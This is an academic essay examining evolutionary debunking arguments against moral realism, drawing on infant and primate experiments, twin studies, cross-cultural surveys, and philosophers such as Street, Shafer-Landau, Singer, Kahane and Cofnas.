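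Some findings suggest that children rely on more ordinary learning. After hearing that members of a group commonly listen to one kind of music, children aged four to thirteen disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving reasons like "that's not allowed". If children had a mechanism specifically for learning what is required, they should not so easily confuse it with what is common. Heyes also questions the evidence from laboratory games in which people pay to punish players who have treated a third person unfairly. People rarely do this in more natural settings when nobody is watching, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter is always watching.

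Heyes proposes instead that we inherit general learning processes, which we share with many other animals, and acquire explicit thinking about norms from the people around us. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) explains that, on this account, people act in ways that win approval and avoid disapproval, and learn to reason about what is appropriate from others' comments. Heyes calls the acquired part a "cognitive gadget". Normative beliefs would then be a cultural product that depends on inherited abilities.

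This alternative is also contested. *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation* (Vogel and Lockwood, 2023) discusses findings that social learning can differ from other learning, both in the brain and in how people process the information. These findings make it harder to attribute all norm learning to completely general processes, though they do not show that evolution produced the difference. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, quoted in Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, suspects that thinking about norms is thinking about a distinctive subject, not "a distinctive way of thinking". If he is right, there may be no special capacity to explain, whether by genes or by culture.

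### Babies and helpers

If babies evaluate other people's behaviour before anyone could have taught them to, that would suggest the tendency has an innate basis. In an experiment described in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Hamlin and Wynn showed babies a puppet that dropped a ball while playing. A second puppet gave the ball back, and a third took it away. An experimenter who did not know which puppet had helped then showed the babies the second and third puppets. Five-month-olds tended to reach for the helper, and three-month-olds looked at it more. Other studies found that babies also preferred puppets that helped someone open a box or climb a hill.

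The hill experiment has not held up well. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a large replication coordinated across many laboratories, found evidence against a preference for the helper. The researchers concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier studies had estimated, develops later, or does not exist. The hill task was one of the best-known sources of evidence, so this result is a reason to be less confident in similar small studies, though it does not refute the experiments with balls and boxes. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, babies did look more at helpers, but they did not reliably evaluate puppets that behaved inconsistently.

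Even if babies do prefer helpers, it is also unclear what that preference means. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* explores whether babies may take helping as a sign that the helper cares about that particular individual, rather than as a sign of good character. Heyes cites evidence that the preference depends on the same neural mechanisms as babies' approach to inanimate objects, which would make it less specifically social than it looks.

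Whichever interpretation is right, a five-month-old who reaches for a puppet has no belief about helping that she could state or question. The experiments test evaluative tendencies, so they bear mainly on the content hypothesis. An inborn liking for helpers could later influence moral judgements, but it would not show that selection favoured the capacity to make them.

### Fairness in other primates

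Street's account requires some evaluative tendencies to be older than language, so other primates are a natural place to look for them. In a 2003 experiment, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had pairs of capuchin monkeys exchange tokens for food. When one monkey got a grape and the other got only cucumber, the second sometimes refused to exchange its token or threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Many people took this as a sign that monkeys object to unfair treatment. The review *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later reports of similar behaviour in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

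But a monkey might refuse cucumber because it has just seen a grape and is disappointed. To distinguish the two explanations, experimenters can put the grape in an empty cage, or show it to both monkeys and then give them both cucumber. If monkeys mind unequal treatment, they should refuse more often when another monkey gets the grape than in either of these controls.

In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) combined the original data from 23 studies of this type, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. The table gives their estimates for all species together, converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the condition made no difference to how likely the animals were to refuse.

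| What might lead the animal to refuse | Studies | Animals | Relative odds of refusing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner gets a better deal | 23 | 302 | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) |
| Better food is on show, whoever gets it | 23 | 302 | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) |
| A partner gets a better deal, compared with better food merely being on show | 17 | 244 | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) |

The last row isolates the effect of unequal treatment, and the best estimate is that there isn't one. The interval is wide enough to allow for a modest effect, and averaging across species could hide an effect in one of them. But Ritov and colleagues found no significant effect in chimpanzees or capuchins separately. The individual chimpanzee studies look unreliable. One study of 20 chimpanzees found that they objected to unequal treatment, another found this only in males, another only in females, and a later study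 of 24 found no effect.

The meta-analysis leaves out experiments with dogs, which often report positive results, and experiments in which animals choose between ways of dividing food. The team also could not get data from seven eligible studies, though only one of these had reported a positive result.

These experiments are also hard to compare with human ones because refusing has a different effect. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing an unfair offer makes the outcome more equal. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that an animal that refuses its food usually makes the outcome less equal, because its partner still gets the better reward. So even a monkey that refused because of its neighbour's grape would not be doing quite what people do when they turn down an unfair offer.

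This weakens the case for an ancient tendency to resent unequal treatment. It does not affect two of Street's main examples, because there is still evidence that other primates look after their young, and a tendency to return favours is different from resentment of inequality. A sense of fairness could also have evolved more recently, in humans alone. Ritov and colleagues report that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to avoid getting less than another child. They suggest that selection for unusually high levels of cooperation may explain this, but four-year-olds could also have learned it.

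### What twins can show

Street doubted that full judgements are heritable. Twin studies can test whether genetic differences help explain differences in moral attitudes today. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar attitudes than fraternal twins do, genes are probably part of the reason.

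In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. Suppose, with invented figures, that identical twins' answers to a moral questionnaire correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.35. Heritability is then 2 × (0.60 − 0.35), or 0.50. The remaining 0.10 of the identical twins' similarity comes from things like growing up in the same home. The calculation assumes that families do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their morals.

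The results so far are mixed. In 2016 Kevin Smith and colleagues reported that "moral foundations", the basic moral concerns in a theory Haidt helped to develop, were neither heritable nor stable over time in a sample of Australian twins. Haidt replied on his website, The Righteous Mind, that the first of their two questionnaires was too short and poor to reveal much about heritability or anything about stability. Zakharin and Bates (2022) then ran two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total and found significant heritability for broad groups of moral concerns. PsyPost's *twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports higher heritability in another Australian study by Bates, at 58% for impartial beneficence (caring about maximising everyone's well-being) and 42% for willingness to cause harm to achieve such goals. Growing up in the same household made little difference.

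These studies use questionnaires about what people think, so they measure something closer to beliefs than to unreflective tendencies. If the higher figures are right, Street was perhaps too quick to assume that genes hardly affect people's full judgements. But this would not make moral attitudes unusual. According to *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, genes typically account for 30% to 60% of the variation in psychological traits. Genes may influence moral attitudes only through general traits such as how sympathetic or anxious someone is.

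More importantly, twin studies cannot show which of the three hypotheses is correct, because a trait's heritability does not show whether it was selected for. Reading ability is heritable, but our ancestors could not read. Selection surely favoured having two legs, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero because nearly all differences in it come from accidents. When selection strongly favours a trait, it tends to remove the genetic variation that twin studies measure. A universal moral capacity could therefore be an adaptation and show no heritability, and highly heritable moral attitudes could be by-products.

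### Norms across societies

Levy and Levy complain that Street provides no evidence for her claim that certain judgements are common across times and cultures. Other researchers have since provided some. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues propose that morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation, and predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. They checked this against anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the descriptions almost always mentioned these behaviours and uniformly presented them as good. In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used software to search descriptions of 256 societies and found most of the seven values in most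 of the societies.

Surveys like these are about norms and stated values, so they bear more directly on beliefs than the primate and infant experiments do. But they show what people praise and not how much they require, and Levy and Levy argue that societies differ a great deal in the details. For example, virtually all societies prohibit some incest, but they disagree about which relatives count. Probably all of them prohibit some harm, yet some allow people to harm outsiders, or women and disabled people within the group. Jean Ensminger, Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people in economic games across a wide range of societies differed substantially in what they offered and would accept.

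A very general norm may also be universal for reasons that have little to do with selection. People everywhere cover their heads in strong sun, but they hardly need an instinct for it, because it is an obvious solution to a common problem. Levy and Levy think a norm against indiscriminate harm could have spread the same way. Curry's own theory allows for this, since it includes cultural solutions as well as biological ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another explanation that realists will like, which is that people in different societies may agree about harm partly because they have recognised that it matters morally.

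Large experiments show a similar mixture of agreement and variation. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. Preferences followed the same qualitative pattern in every country, but their strength differed substantially. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* found that people favoured their compatriots to a similar degree in all the countries studied, and suggests that culture may do more to explain differences in how people cooperate with strangers. The finding about compatriots concerns behaviour, and fits Street's claim that people tend to favour their own group. However, nations are too recent for selection to have favoured loyalty to them specifically, so any evolved tendency would have to be more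 general.

Levy and Levy also argue that moral norms change too quickly for biological evolution to be the main cause. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed greatly within a few centuries or even decades. This is a good argument that culture explains the changes, but a weaker one that evolved tendencies have little influence. Cuisines, for example, also change quickly and vary enormously between countries, but people everywhere still like fat and sugar.

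### Does the debunker need the details?

Debunkers can reply that they do not need any particular evolutionary story. Kahane says it is enough that some such story is likely to be true, and Vavova calls the particular empirical claim "replaceable". Levy and Levy answer that this assumes a suitable story is available, which is what they dispute. Debunkers could instead claim only that if selection explains our moral beliefs, we are not justified in holding them, but then they would lose their advantage over the traditional sceptic.

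Kahane and Vavova have a point, since we can be confident that selection played some part in parental love without knowing exactly how it evolved. But the biological theories that Street uses do not extend from parental love to moral beliefs in general. Kin selection does not predict that relatives will always help one another. It predicts conflict between parents and their children when helping reduces the helper's fitness enough relative to the benefits. Most models of reciprocal altruism involve only two individuals at a time, who differ only in their strategies, whereas moral rules often concern large groups and people of different status. Above all, these models explain how individuals behave without specifying what they think or feel.

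Levy and Levy also suspect that Street chose convenient examples. If selection shaped the content of morality, one might expect more people to believe that contraception is wrong, that philandering is fine or that a man may kill his stepchildren. Few people believe these things, while many hold impartial beliefs that have no obvious reproductive advantage. Street's account allows her to reply that culture and reflection have pulled our judgements away from our evolved tendencies. Levy and Levy respond that she first needs to show that selection gave us those tendencies. This seems plausible for some of them, such as caring for one's children. But the more Street attributes to culture and reflection, the harder it is to maintain that selection has thoroughly shaped our moral beliefs, as D5 requires.

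## Impartial concern as a test case

Debunkers mostly decide which moral beliefs selection has shaped by asking which ones would have helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Some beliefs do badly on this test. Many people think they ought to help strangers abroad who will never repay them, that people who will live in three hundred years matter as much as people alive today, or that it is wrong to hurt mice for fun. People who act on these beliefs give up time or money they could have spent on their own families. If selection did not produce these beliefs, realists may be able to use them to check the beliefs it did produce.

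### The Natural Reply

Shafer-Landau calls this strategy the Natural Reply. In plain words, it runs:

- **N1.** If evolution did not produce some of our well-supported moral beliefs, and we can know which ones these are, we can use them to judge how plausible the others are.
- **N2.** Evolution did not produce some of our well-supported moral beliefs.
- **N3.** We can know which ones these are.
- **N4.** So we can use them to judge how plausible the others are.

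A belief is well supported, in this sense, if it deserves a good deal of confidence before anyone questions its origins. A belief can serve as a check only if it is well supported, evolution has not influenced it, and we can tell that it hasn't.

If N2 is true, it casts doubt on D5, the premise that evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties. The reply might also provide the confirmation that, according to D3, we lack. If the beliefs that selection had not influenced supported many of those it had, that would be some evidence that our moral faculties are reliable.

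Debunkers cannot easily object when realists look for credible beliefs that do not seem adaptive. To claim that a belief has an evolutionary origin, debunkers need some way to tell which beliefs have one and which don't, and realists can use the same method. Shafer-Landau argues that, by the debunkers' own standards, a credible belief that does not look adaptive probably has another source.

The check also needs beliefs with enough content to test others against, so it cannot rely on the purely formal principles that Michael Huemer, another realist, has proposed. Shafer-Landau suggests beliefs about impartial benevolence, compassion for vulnerable strangers, kindness to small animals, concern for distant peoples and future generations, and speaking truth to power.

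Suppose that impartial benevolence, the belief that everyone's good matters equally, met all three conditions. We could then use it to examine the belief that parents should put their own children first. That belief might survive in a modified form, because children probably do better overall if each has adults who care about them in particular. The belief that foreigners matter less because they are foreign would not survive. So the Natural Reply might support much less of ordinary morality than realists hope, depending on which beliefs we start from.

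### Beliefs that selection should not have favoured

Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, develops the case for N2 in more detail. He argues that evolution cannot undermine a belief it does not explain, just as a faulty clock cannot undermine your belief that it is four o'clock if you never looked at the clock.

Bartle imagines inheriting £1 million. You could spend it on yourself, your family or both, or you could keep only what you and your family need to survive and give the rest to whichever charities do the most good. Impartial benevolence seems to require the last option. But if natural selection had determined whom we care about, we would expect people to care most about themselves and their close relatives, less about their wider group, and hardly at all about outsiders or other species.

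He also discusses several beliefs that do not depend on full impartiality:

- The environmental philosopher Dale Jamieson regards voluntary childlessness as a moral ideal, and accepts that acting on it almost always reduces one's biological fitness.
- Public generosity can earn a person a useful reputation, but Jesus told people to give in secret.
- A desire for revenge may have deterred cheats and bullies. In Plato's *Crito*, however, Socrates and Crito agree that one should not repay evil with evil, though Socrates remarks that few people will ever believe this.
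- Most people think it much worse to blind a stranger than to spend money on a CD when the same money could have prevented someone's blindness. Roger Crisp, who devised this example, thinks evolution can explain the difference, since groups need rules against harming members more than they need rules requiring help. Utilitarians reject the distinction anyway.

These examples vary in strength. Childlessness most obviously reduces reproduction, but what matters is what helped our ancestors, who did not have modern contraception. Sexual desire and affection for children were usually enough to make them reproduce, without a belief that they ought to. Similarly, Bartle notes that in small groups of hunter-gatherers, anyone you met might well have been a relative. A tendency to help whoever was in front of you could have been adaptive then, even if it now leads you to help people you have no connection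 with. So the fact that a belief leads people to have fewer children today is weaker evidence than it seems against an evolutionary explanation of that belief.

Shafer-Landau's conditions are also in tension with each other. Bartle observes that evolved traits are usually widespread in a species, so a belief that few people hold is less likely to have evolved. Ethical veganism and the belief that one should always maximise total well-being are therefore good candidates for being free of evolutionary influence, but their rarity also makes it harder to claim that they are highly credible from the outset. By contrast, hardly anyone doubts that compassion for a suffering stranger is good, but it closely resembles feelings that selection could have favoured.

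### Direct and indirect explanations

A belief is a direct product of selection if selection favoured a disposition to hold it. It is an indirect product if selection favoured some other disposition, which then led people to the belief. Even a belief that harms its holder's reproductive chances can be an indirect product, just as an evolved taste for sugar can lead people to eat so much that they damage their health.

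Shafer-Landau accepts that selection did not directly produce all of our credible moral beliefs, but recognises that it might have done so indirectly. Sympathy and a tendency to return favours were useful to our ancestors, and debunkers can suggest that these dispositions then led people to care about strangers, animals and future generations. Lillehammer writes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that Darwin similarly thought it likely that human sympathies could extend to all creatures that can feel.

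Shafer-Landau replies that debunkers have the burden of proof. They grant that many moral beliefs deserve some initial trust, so to remove that trust they must give us good grounds for accepting every premise of their argument. To block the Natural Reply completely, they would need a well-supported indirect explanation of every credible moral belief that looks maladaptive, and they are far from having one for each. If they insist that such explanations must exist, their view risks becoming untestable, because they would count adaptive beliefs as evidence of evolutionary influence but refuse to count maladaptive beliefs as evidence against it.

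The complaint about untestability is fair against a debunker who merely asserts an explanation, but an indirect explanation can make predictions. If concern for animals is an extension of sympathy for human babies, people should find it easier to care about seals than about eels, and they do seem to. If it came entirely from the thought that all suffering matters equally, an animal's looks should make no difference. A realist could reply that sympathy merely makes some suffering easier to notice, and that people who reflect will try to correct for this bias. Researchers could at least investigate these claims.

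The point about the burden of proof also helps the Natural Reply less than it helps a more modest defence. If nobody has shown that selection produced your concern for strangers, you may be entitled to keep it, but it doesn't follow that you can use it to check your other beliefs. A detective who suspects that most of the witnesses in a case were bribed need not assume that a particular witness is lying, but he should not settle the case by relying on one whose bank account he hasn't examined. N3 requires us to know which beliefs are free of influence, and this takes more than a lack of proof that they were influenced.

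Debunkers could also fall back on their weaker argument, which requires only a reasonable chance that D5 is true. Shafer-Landau answers that this argument works only if evolutionary influence would make reliability a massive coincidence, so the dispute again depends on D1.

Selection may have only partly shaped concern for strangers, although both sides tend to assume that it either produced a belief or left it alone. The more natural view is that evolved sympathy partly explains why people care about suffering at all, while something else explains why they came to think that distance makes no difference. If so, evolution influenced the belief, and N2 is false of it. But selection did not thoroughly shape it, since sympathy alone was compatible with caring only about one's neighbours. Impartial concern therefore works better as evidence against D5 than as a secure foundation for the rest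 of morality.

### An argument for utilitarianism

Some philosophers accept that natural selection undermines most of our moral beliefs and welcome the result. Utilitarians think we should always do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everybody's equally. Common-sense morality conflicts with this in many ways. For example, it allows us to favour our families, and it forbids some harmful acts even when they would do more good than harm. If evolution explains the common-sense beliefs but not the utilitarian ones, that seems to support utilitarianism.

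Peter Singer and Joshua Greene both argue that selection heavily influenced characteristically deontological intuitions, which concern duties and prohibitions that hold whatever the consequences. They think intuitions about producing good outcomes come mostly from rational reflection. Shafer-Landau objects that they apply their standard unevenly. Singer says that the intuition that it is bad when a person is killed does not seem to be a product of our evolutionary past. But a strong aversion to death is surely adaptive, and if a belief looks adaptive, Singer takes that as nearly enough to show that it has an evolutionary explanation.

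Singer later defended a more careful version with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. It starts from a problem that troubled the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. He found two principles self-evident: rational egoism, the view that each person should pursue her own good, and universal benevolence, the view that she should promote everyone's good impartially. He could not find a reason to prefer one to the other, and called the conflict the dualism of practical reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution gives us a reason to prefer universal benevolence. They think selection would have made egoism seem compelling whether or not it was true, but would not have done the same for benevolence.

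In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) describes a proposal that sets three requirements for an intuition to be as reliable as possible. Careful reflection must leave us convinced that the intuition is self-evident, other careful thinkers must independently agree, and we must not be able to plausibly explain it as a product of evolution or another process unconnected with its truth. The proposal's proponents think universal benevolence meets all three requirements and that, like higher mathematics, it comes from our capacity to reason.

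One weakness is that selection does not obviously favour egoism. Crisp pointed out that it should favour something more like altruism towards relatives, which is neither egoistic nor impartial. A parent who starves so that her children can eat sacrifices her own interests but may have many grandchildren. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that selection explains some concern for oneself and some for one's family, and that both conflict with impartiality. But that makes it harder to show that evolution explains Sidgwick's egoistic principle, which gives no special weight to family.

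In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), Kahane grants utilitarians their claims about egoism and benevolence, but argues that their strategy of using evolutionary explanations to discredit partiality still defeats itself. Universal benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good, but does not specify what is good for anyone. Utilitarians usually specify this by appealing to beliefs about suffering and happiness, and hardly any belief looks more adaptive than the belief that suffering is bad. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits this belief, and utilitarians must then promote everyone's good impartially without knowing what that good is. If the belief that suffering is bad can be defended despite its evolutionary explanation, people who believe in special duties to their children may be able to use a similar defence.

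*Evolution and Utilitarianism* also addresses the problem that the belief in equal consideration lacks substance without an account of well-being. Bartle thinks utilitarians can solve it. He argues that the way evolution usually influences normative judgements does not explain how we recognise that pain is bad. This has some appeal, since someone who burns her hand does not seem to need a theory, or even an intuition, to learn that pain is bad. But at most she learns that her own pain is bad for her. She needs a further step, which egoists refuse to take, to conclude that everybody's pain gives everybody a reason to prevent it.

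In his 2011 paper, Kahane makes a second objection. Even if selection gave us only partial concern, we might have reached impartial concern by extending it through reasoning, and reasoning from a discredited starting point does not make the conclusion any more credible. He imagines a man with a compulsion to count every blade of grass in his back garden. Nothing is special about his garden, so stopping at the fence would be arbitrary, but this hardly gives him a reason to count all the grass in the world. The example is effective because everyone already agrees that counting grass is pointless. Caring about one's children does not seem pointless, even to people who know why parents evolved to do it. A utilitarian could therefore accept that her impartiality grew out of partial concern and still deny that the concern was worthless to begin with, but she could not then dismiss partial concern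 on the ground that it evolved.

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp, 2025), the most recent assessment, re-examines an earlier paper of the same title and is more sympathetic to the utilitarian side. Crisp contrasts the stability of utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoistic ones under close scrutiny of assumptions about evolution and personal identity. However, his views on moral knowledge and on disagreement between equally competent thinkers make him more sceptical.

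### How universal benevolence might have arisen

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's requirement of independent agreement depends on a historical claim, which Cofnas disputes. They cite versions of the Golden Rule (treat others as you would like to be treated) from Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist sources. They admit that these rules do not require universal benevolence, but think the rules do require impartiality.

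Cofnas thinks this reads too much into a few quotations. In Leviticus, the command to love your neighbour follows a ban on bearing grudges against your own people, and most rabbinic commentators took "neighbour" to mean a fellow Jew. Confucians explicitly rejected impartial concern. None of the versions Cofnas examines requires anyone to maximise the good of all sentient beings. He suggests that moral teachers in different places simply discovered that people behave better when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Most advocates of universal benevolence have been English-speaking philosophers writing since the late eighteenth century. Even among philosophers, a survey published in 2014 found that fewer than a quarter were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians.

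Cofnas explains why people came to believe in impartial concern by citing four influences that he thinks have no connection with moral truth. First, natural selection favoured empathy because it led people to help relatives and those who would help in return. Second, people pursue their own interests. Third, they try to remove inconsistencies from their moral judgements. Fourth, they are more open to outsiders when they feel safe and prosperous than when they face disease, scarcity or attack.

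In 1780, when Jeremy Bentham first had his principle of utility printed, Britain was rich, hard to invade and increasingly dependent on foreign trade. Cofnas suggests that these conditions widened people's sympathies, in a country that still practised slavery, colonialism and cruelty to animals. Thinkers who noticed that these practices conflicted with their sympathies looked for a difference between the groups treated well and those treated badly that would justify the practices. Christians could appeal to humans' special place in creation, but Bentham could not. Nor could he appeal to humans' capacity for reason, since an adult horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He concluded that what matters is whether a creature can suffer, which leads easily to counting all suffering equally.

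This is the kind of indirect explanation that Shafer-Landau asked for, though Cofnas admits that it is speculative. He calls it a "how-possibly" explanation, which combines well-established generalisations with guesses about particular circumstances. He thinks such explanations can be enough to debunk a belief. Scientists do not know exactly why some people have visions of an afterlife when they nearly die, but hallucination is a plausible explanation, so he argues that these visions do not justify belief in an afterlife. Non-natural moral facts are similarly extraordinary, and we should not accept them to explain beliefs that familiar causes could explain. William FitzPatrick objects that simplicity is a virtue only if the world is as simple as the debunker thinks, which realists deny.

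Cofnas's history fits Britain reasonably well but fits one of his own examples badly. Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BCE, taught people to care about everyone in the world as they cared about themselves. He lived in the Warring States period, a time of economic growth but also violent conflict. Cofnas attributes Mozi's impartiality to Mozi's religious belief that Heaven regards all people equally. That may be right, but then safety and prosperity are not necessary for impartial ideas, and a realist can ask why people in such different circumstances kept arriving at them.

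Cofnas's account gives reasoning a large role. Bentham's argument about the horse and the baby is a good one against anyone who thinks that rationality makes pain matter. Cofnas replies that removing inconsistencies leads to truth only if the starting intuitions are reliable. So his explanation discredits universal benevolence only with the further claim that empathy, from which much of that benevolence started, is no guide to what matters.

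### Moral change over centuries

Changes across whole societies are easier to document than individual beliefs are to trace. Huemer argues that societies have been converging on liberal values, by which he means moral equality, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Societies have largely abandoned slavery, judicial torture and duelling. In 1804 the vice-president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over insulting remarks, which would be unthinkable now.

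Like Levy and Levy, Huemer thinks such changes are too fast for selection to explain. In a passage Bartle quotes, he says there is no reason to think that racists in the 1960s "started having fewer children than non-racists". It also seems unlikely that so many societies would drift in the same direction by chance. Huemer concludes that the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised that liberal values are correct.

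Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell also think that moral concern has widened in ways that a fixed, tribal human nature would not predict, but they propose that this happened because people evolved a flexible psychology, without appealing to moral facts. When outsiders seem to threaten disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, people adopt a morality that excludes them. When conditions are less harsh, people can include them without serious risk, as our ancestors sometimes could when outsiders offered trade or mates. If this is right, a rapid change in moral beliefs does not show that evolution had little to do with them, because the same evolved psychology can produce different beliefs in different conditions.

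Cofnas thinks this leaves out power. He argues that men oppressed women because they could ignore what women wanted, not because they saw them as a dangerous, disease-ridden outgroup. On his account, most people have always preferred not to be bullied, enslaved or killed, and have established fairly liberal rules whenever they had the strength to enforce them. Among nomadic hunter-gatherers, coalitions of men prevented anyone from dominating the rest. Farming then made large hierarchies and armies possible, and ordinary people lost most of this protection until they could organise to win it back.

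Success also spread from one group to another. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard the state's new constitution read aloud in public, including its statement that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas argues that self-interest explains such cases better than moral discovery does. He asks why, if the American colonists had discovered a truth about equality, so many of them failed to apply it to their slaves.

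He makes a similar point about violence. Europe had about 35 murders a year per 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 3 now. Huemer attributes part of the decline to changing values, but better government may account for much of it. The American murder rate fell by about half after the 1990s, and nobody attributes that to a matching rise in Americans' disapproval of murder. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with very high rates of death in war, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop.

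This explanation is persuasive about murder and war, where people may have wanted peace all along but lacked the means to secure it. It also explains why oppressed people demand better treatment, but it is less good at explaining why people who were not oppressed sometimes agreed with them. Buchanan and Powell note that concern for animals has grown in many countries, although animals cannot protest, vote or rebel. Cofnas has to explain such cases by empathy, which he thinks grows stronger as life becomes more peaceful and people become more sensitive to violence. Abolitionists relied on empathy when they distributed drawings of the conditions on slave ships, and Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved people.

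But those drawings also taught people something true about what slavery involved, by showing how traders packed slaves into a ship, and this plausibly gave them a better basis for judging it. Cofnas would say that the information changed their minds only because selection had already made them respond to suffering. Realists can agree, and add that responding to suffering is how people find out that it matters. Cofnas thinks that the evolutionary explanation of empathy puts the burden on realists to show this. So the history of abolition does not settle the dispute, which again depends on whether people learn through empathy that suffering matters.

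The convergence is also less impartial than it may sound. Cofnas observes that most societies now accept, at least in principle, that all their citizens deserve equal protection, but that no mainstream politician proposes to divide a country's resources among the world's people according to need. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% said this was too much and 6% said it was too little. Concern for distant strangers, which Shafer-Landau wanted to use as a check on other beliefs, has made much less progress than equality at home.

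Huemer is still right that natural selection did not directly cause these changes. Cofnas can debunk liberal beliefs only by combining biology with politics and history. Whether a belief with that sort of origin is more trustworthy than an evolved one is a separate question. Several of the causes in Cofnas's account, such as armies, constitutions and police forces, are not evolutionary pressures towards particular moral beliefs, and this is what matters for D5.

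### Should evolved beliefs be more alike?

Bartle makes a more general argument from moral disagreement. Philosophers usually direct such arguments at realists, asking why people disagree so much if there are moral facts to discover, but Bartle directs his at Street. Our ancestors faced much the same pressures during the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and those pressures gave us broadly the same organs and mental abilities. If they had also shaped most of our moral beliefs, Bartle argues, we should find roughly the same moral beliefs everywhere. We find radical disagreement instead, so Bartle concludes that those pressures probably did not shape most of our moral beliefs.

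He points to disagreement within societies as well as between them. Some Americans think abortion is permissible and others think it is not, yet the two groups did not evolve separately. He thinks selection might explain one of these beliefs but cannot explain both. People also change their minds. Someone who is left-wing at twenty and conservative at sixty has kept the same genes, so genes alone cannot have determined his views.

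This is a sound objection to the idea that selection fixed our moral beliefs in detail. But Street claims only a loose influence, through shared tendencies, and people who share these tendencies can still reach opposite conclusions if they hold different beliefs about the facts or weigh the tendencies differently. Two people may both feel strongly that one must protect children and that nobody should control another person's body, yet disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether a foetus is a child. The flexible psychology that Buchanan and Powell describe would lead safe and threatened societies to disagree even if everyone had inherited the same mind.

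Bartle anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that the effects of genes depend on the environment, but says that anyone who relies on this must explain which environments produce which moral beliefs. Buchanan and Powell have begun to explain this for attitudes to outsiders. Nobody has done so for morality as a whole, and without such an explanation, Street's claim that selection has "thoroughly saturated" our values is difficult to test against the disagreement we observe.

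Bartle also mentions people who are undecided. Someone who wonders whether to cut her carbon emissions may think of the harm to future generations, then of how tiny her own contribution is, and then of what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Her opinion may change several times while she thinks, although her genes and surroundings stay the same. Bartle takes this as a sign that deliberation influences moral judgement in its own right. Street could answer that the woman is responding to several evolved tendencies in turn, such as concern for her own comfort and dislike of people who don't do their share, and that her conclusion depends on which of them is strongest.

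## How stepping back could change what explains a judgement

Street thinks deliberation is more than a contest between evolved tendencies. She grants that a full explanation of why people hold their values would have to mention "the large influence of rational reflection". When she claims that different basic tendencies would have given us judgements loosely corresponding to those tendencies, she is talking about the general content of human values.

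Street imagines lion-like humans who see nothing wrong with killing another male's offspring. She also imagines humans who evolved like bonobos and feel that all sorts of circumstances call for sex with all sorts of partners. Humans who evolved like social insects would feel an overwhelming pull to serve the community and hardly any to protect themselves. They would think their own survival good only so far as it was useful to everyone else. Street thinks that if such creatures could reflect, they would presumably have developed moral outlooks to match these tendencies.

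This is hard to deny as a prediction about what most of them would think, but it is compatible with very different views about how tendencies affect reasoning.

### How much a tendency might settle

Suppose some of the lion-like humans become philosophers. Their tendencies might determine their conclusions, so that however long they argued, they would still approve of infanticide and only get better at defending it. Or the tendencies might limit their conclusions, so that they could disagree about when killing a rival's offspring was excusable, but no argument would convince them it was murder. Or the tendencies might supply only a starting point. Early philosophers would take infanticide for granted, later ones would ask what the infants had done to deserve it, and eventually they would agree with us.

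Street's claim could be true in all these cases, at least for a long time. If tendencies supply only a starting point, it would eventually stop being true of people who had reflected enough. Street rules out the view that tendencies determine everything, since she denies that people "automatically or inevitably" accept the judgements that match their tendencies. But when she calls our values "saturated" with evolutionary influence, she seems to mean that evolution gave us more than a starting point. McKay (2023), who defends debunking arguments in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, is more definite, and thinks evolution does not determine the contents of our moral beliefs but "constrains them heavily", by limiting our innate biases, our concepts and the forms our culture can take.

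A limit on reasoning does not always distort it. Human memory, for example, limits which proofs mathematicians can find without pushing them towards false theorems. Evolved limits would threaten moral knowledge only if they kept people away from moral truths or steered them towards certain answers regardless of whether those answers were true.

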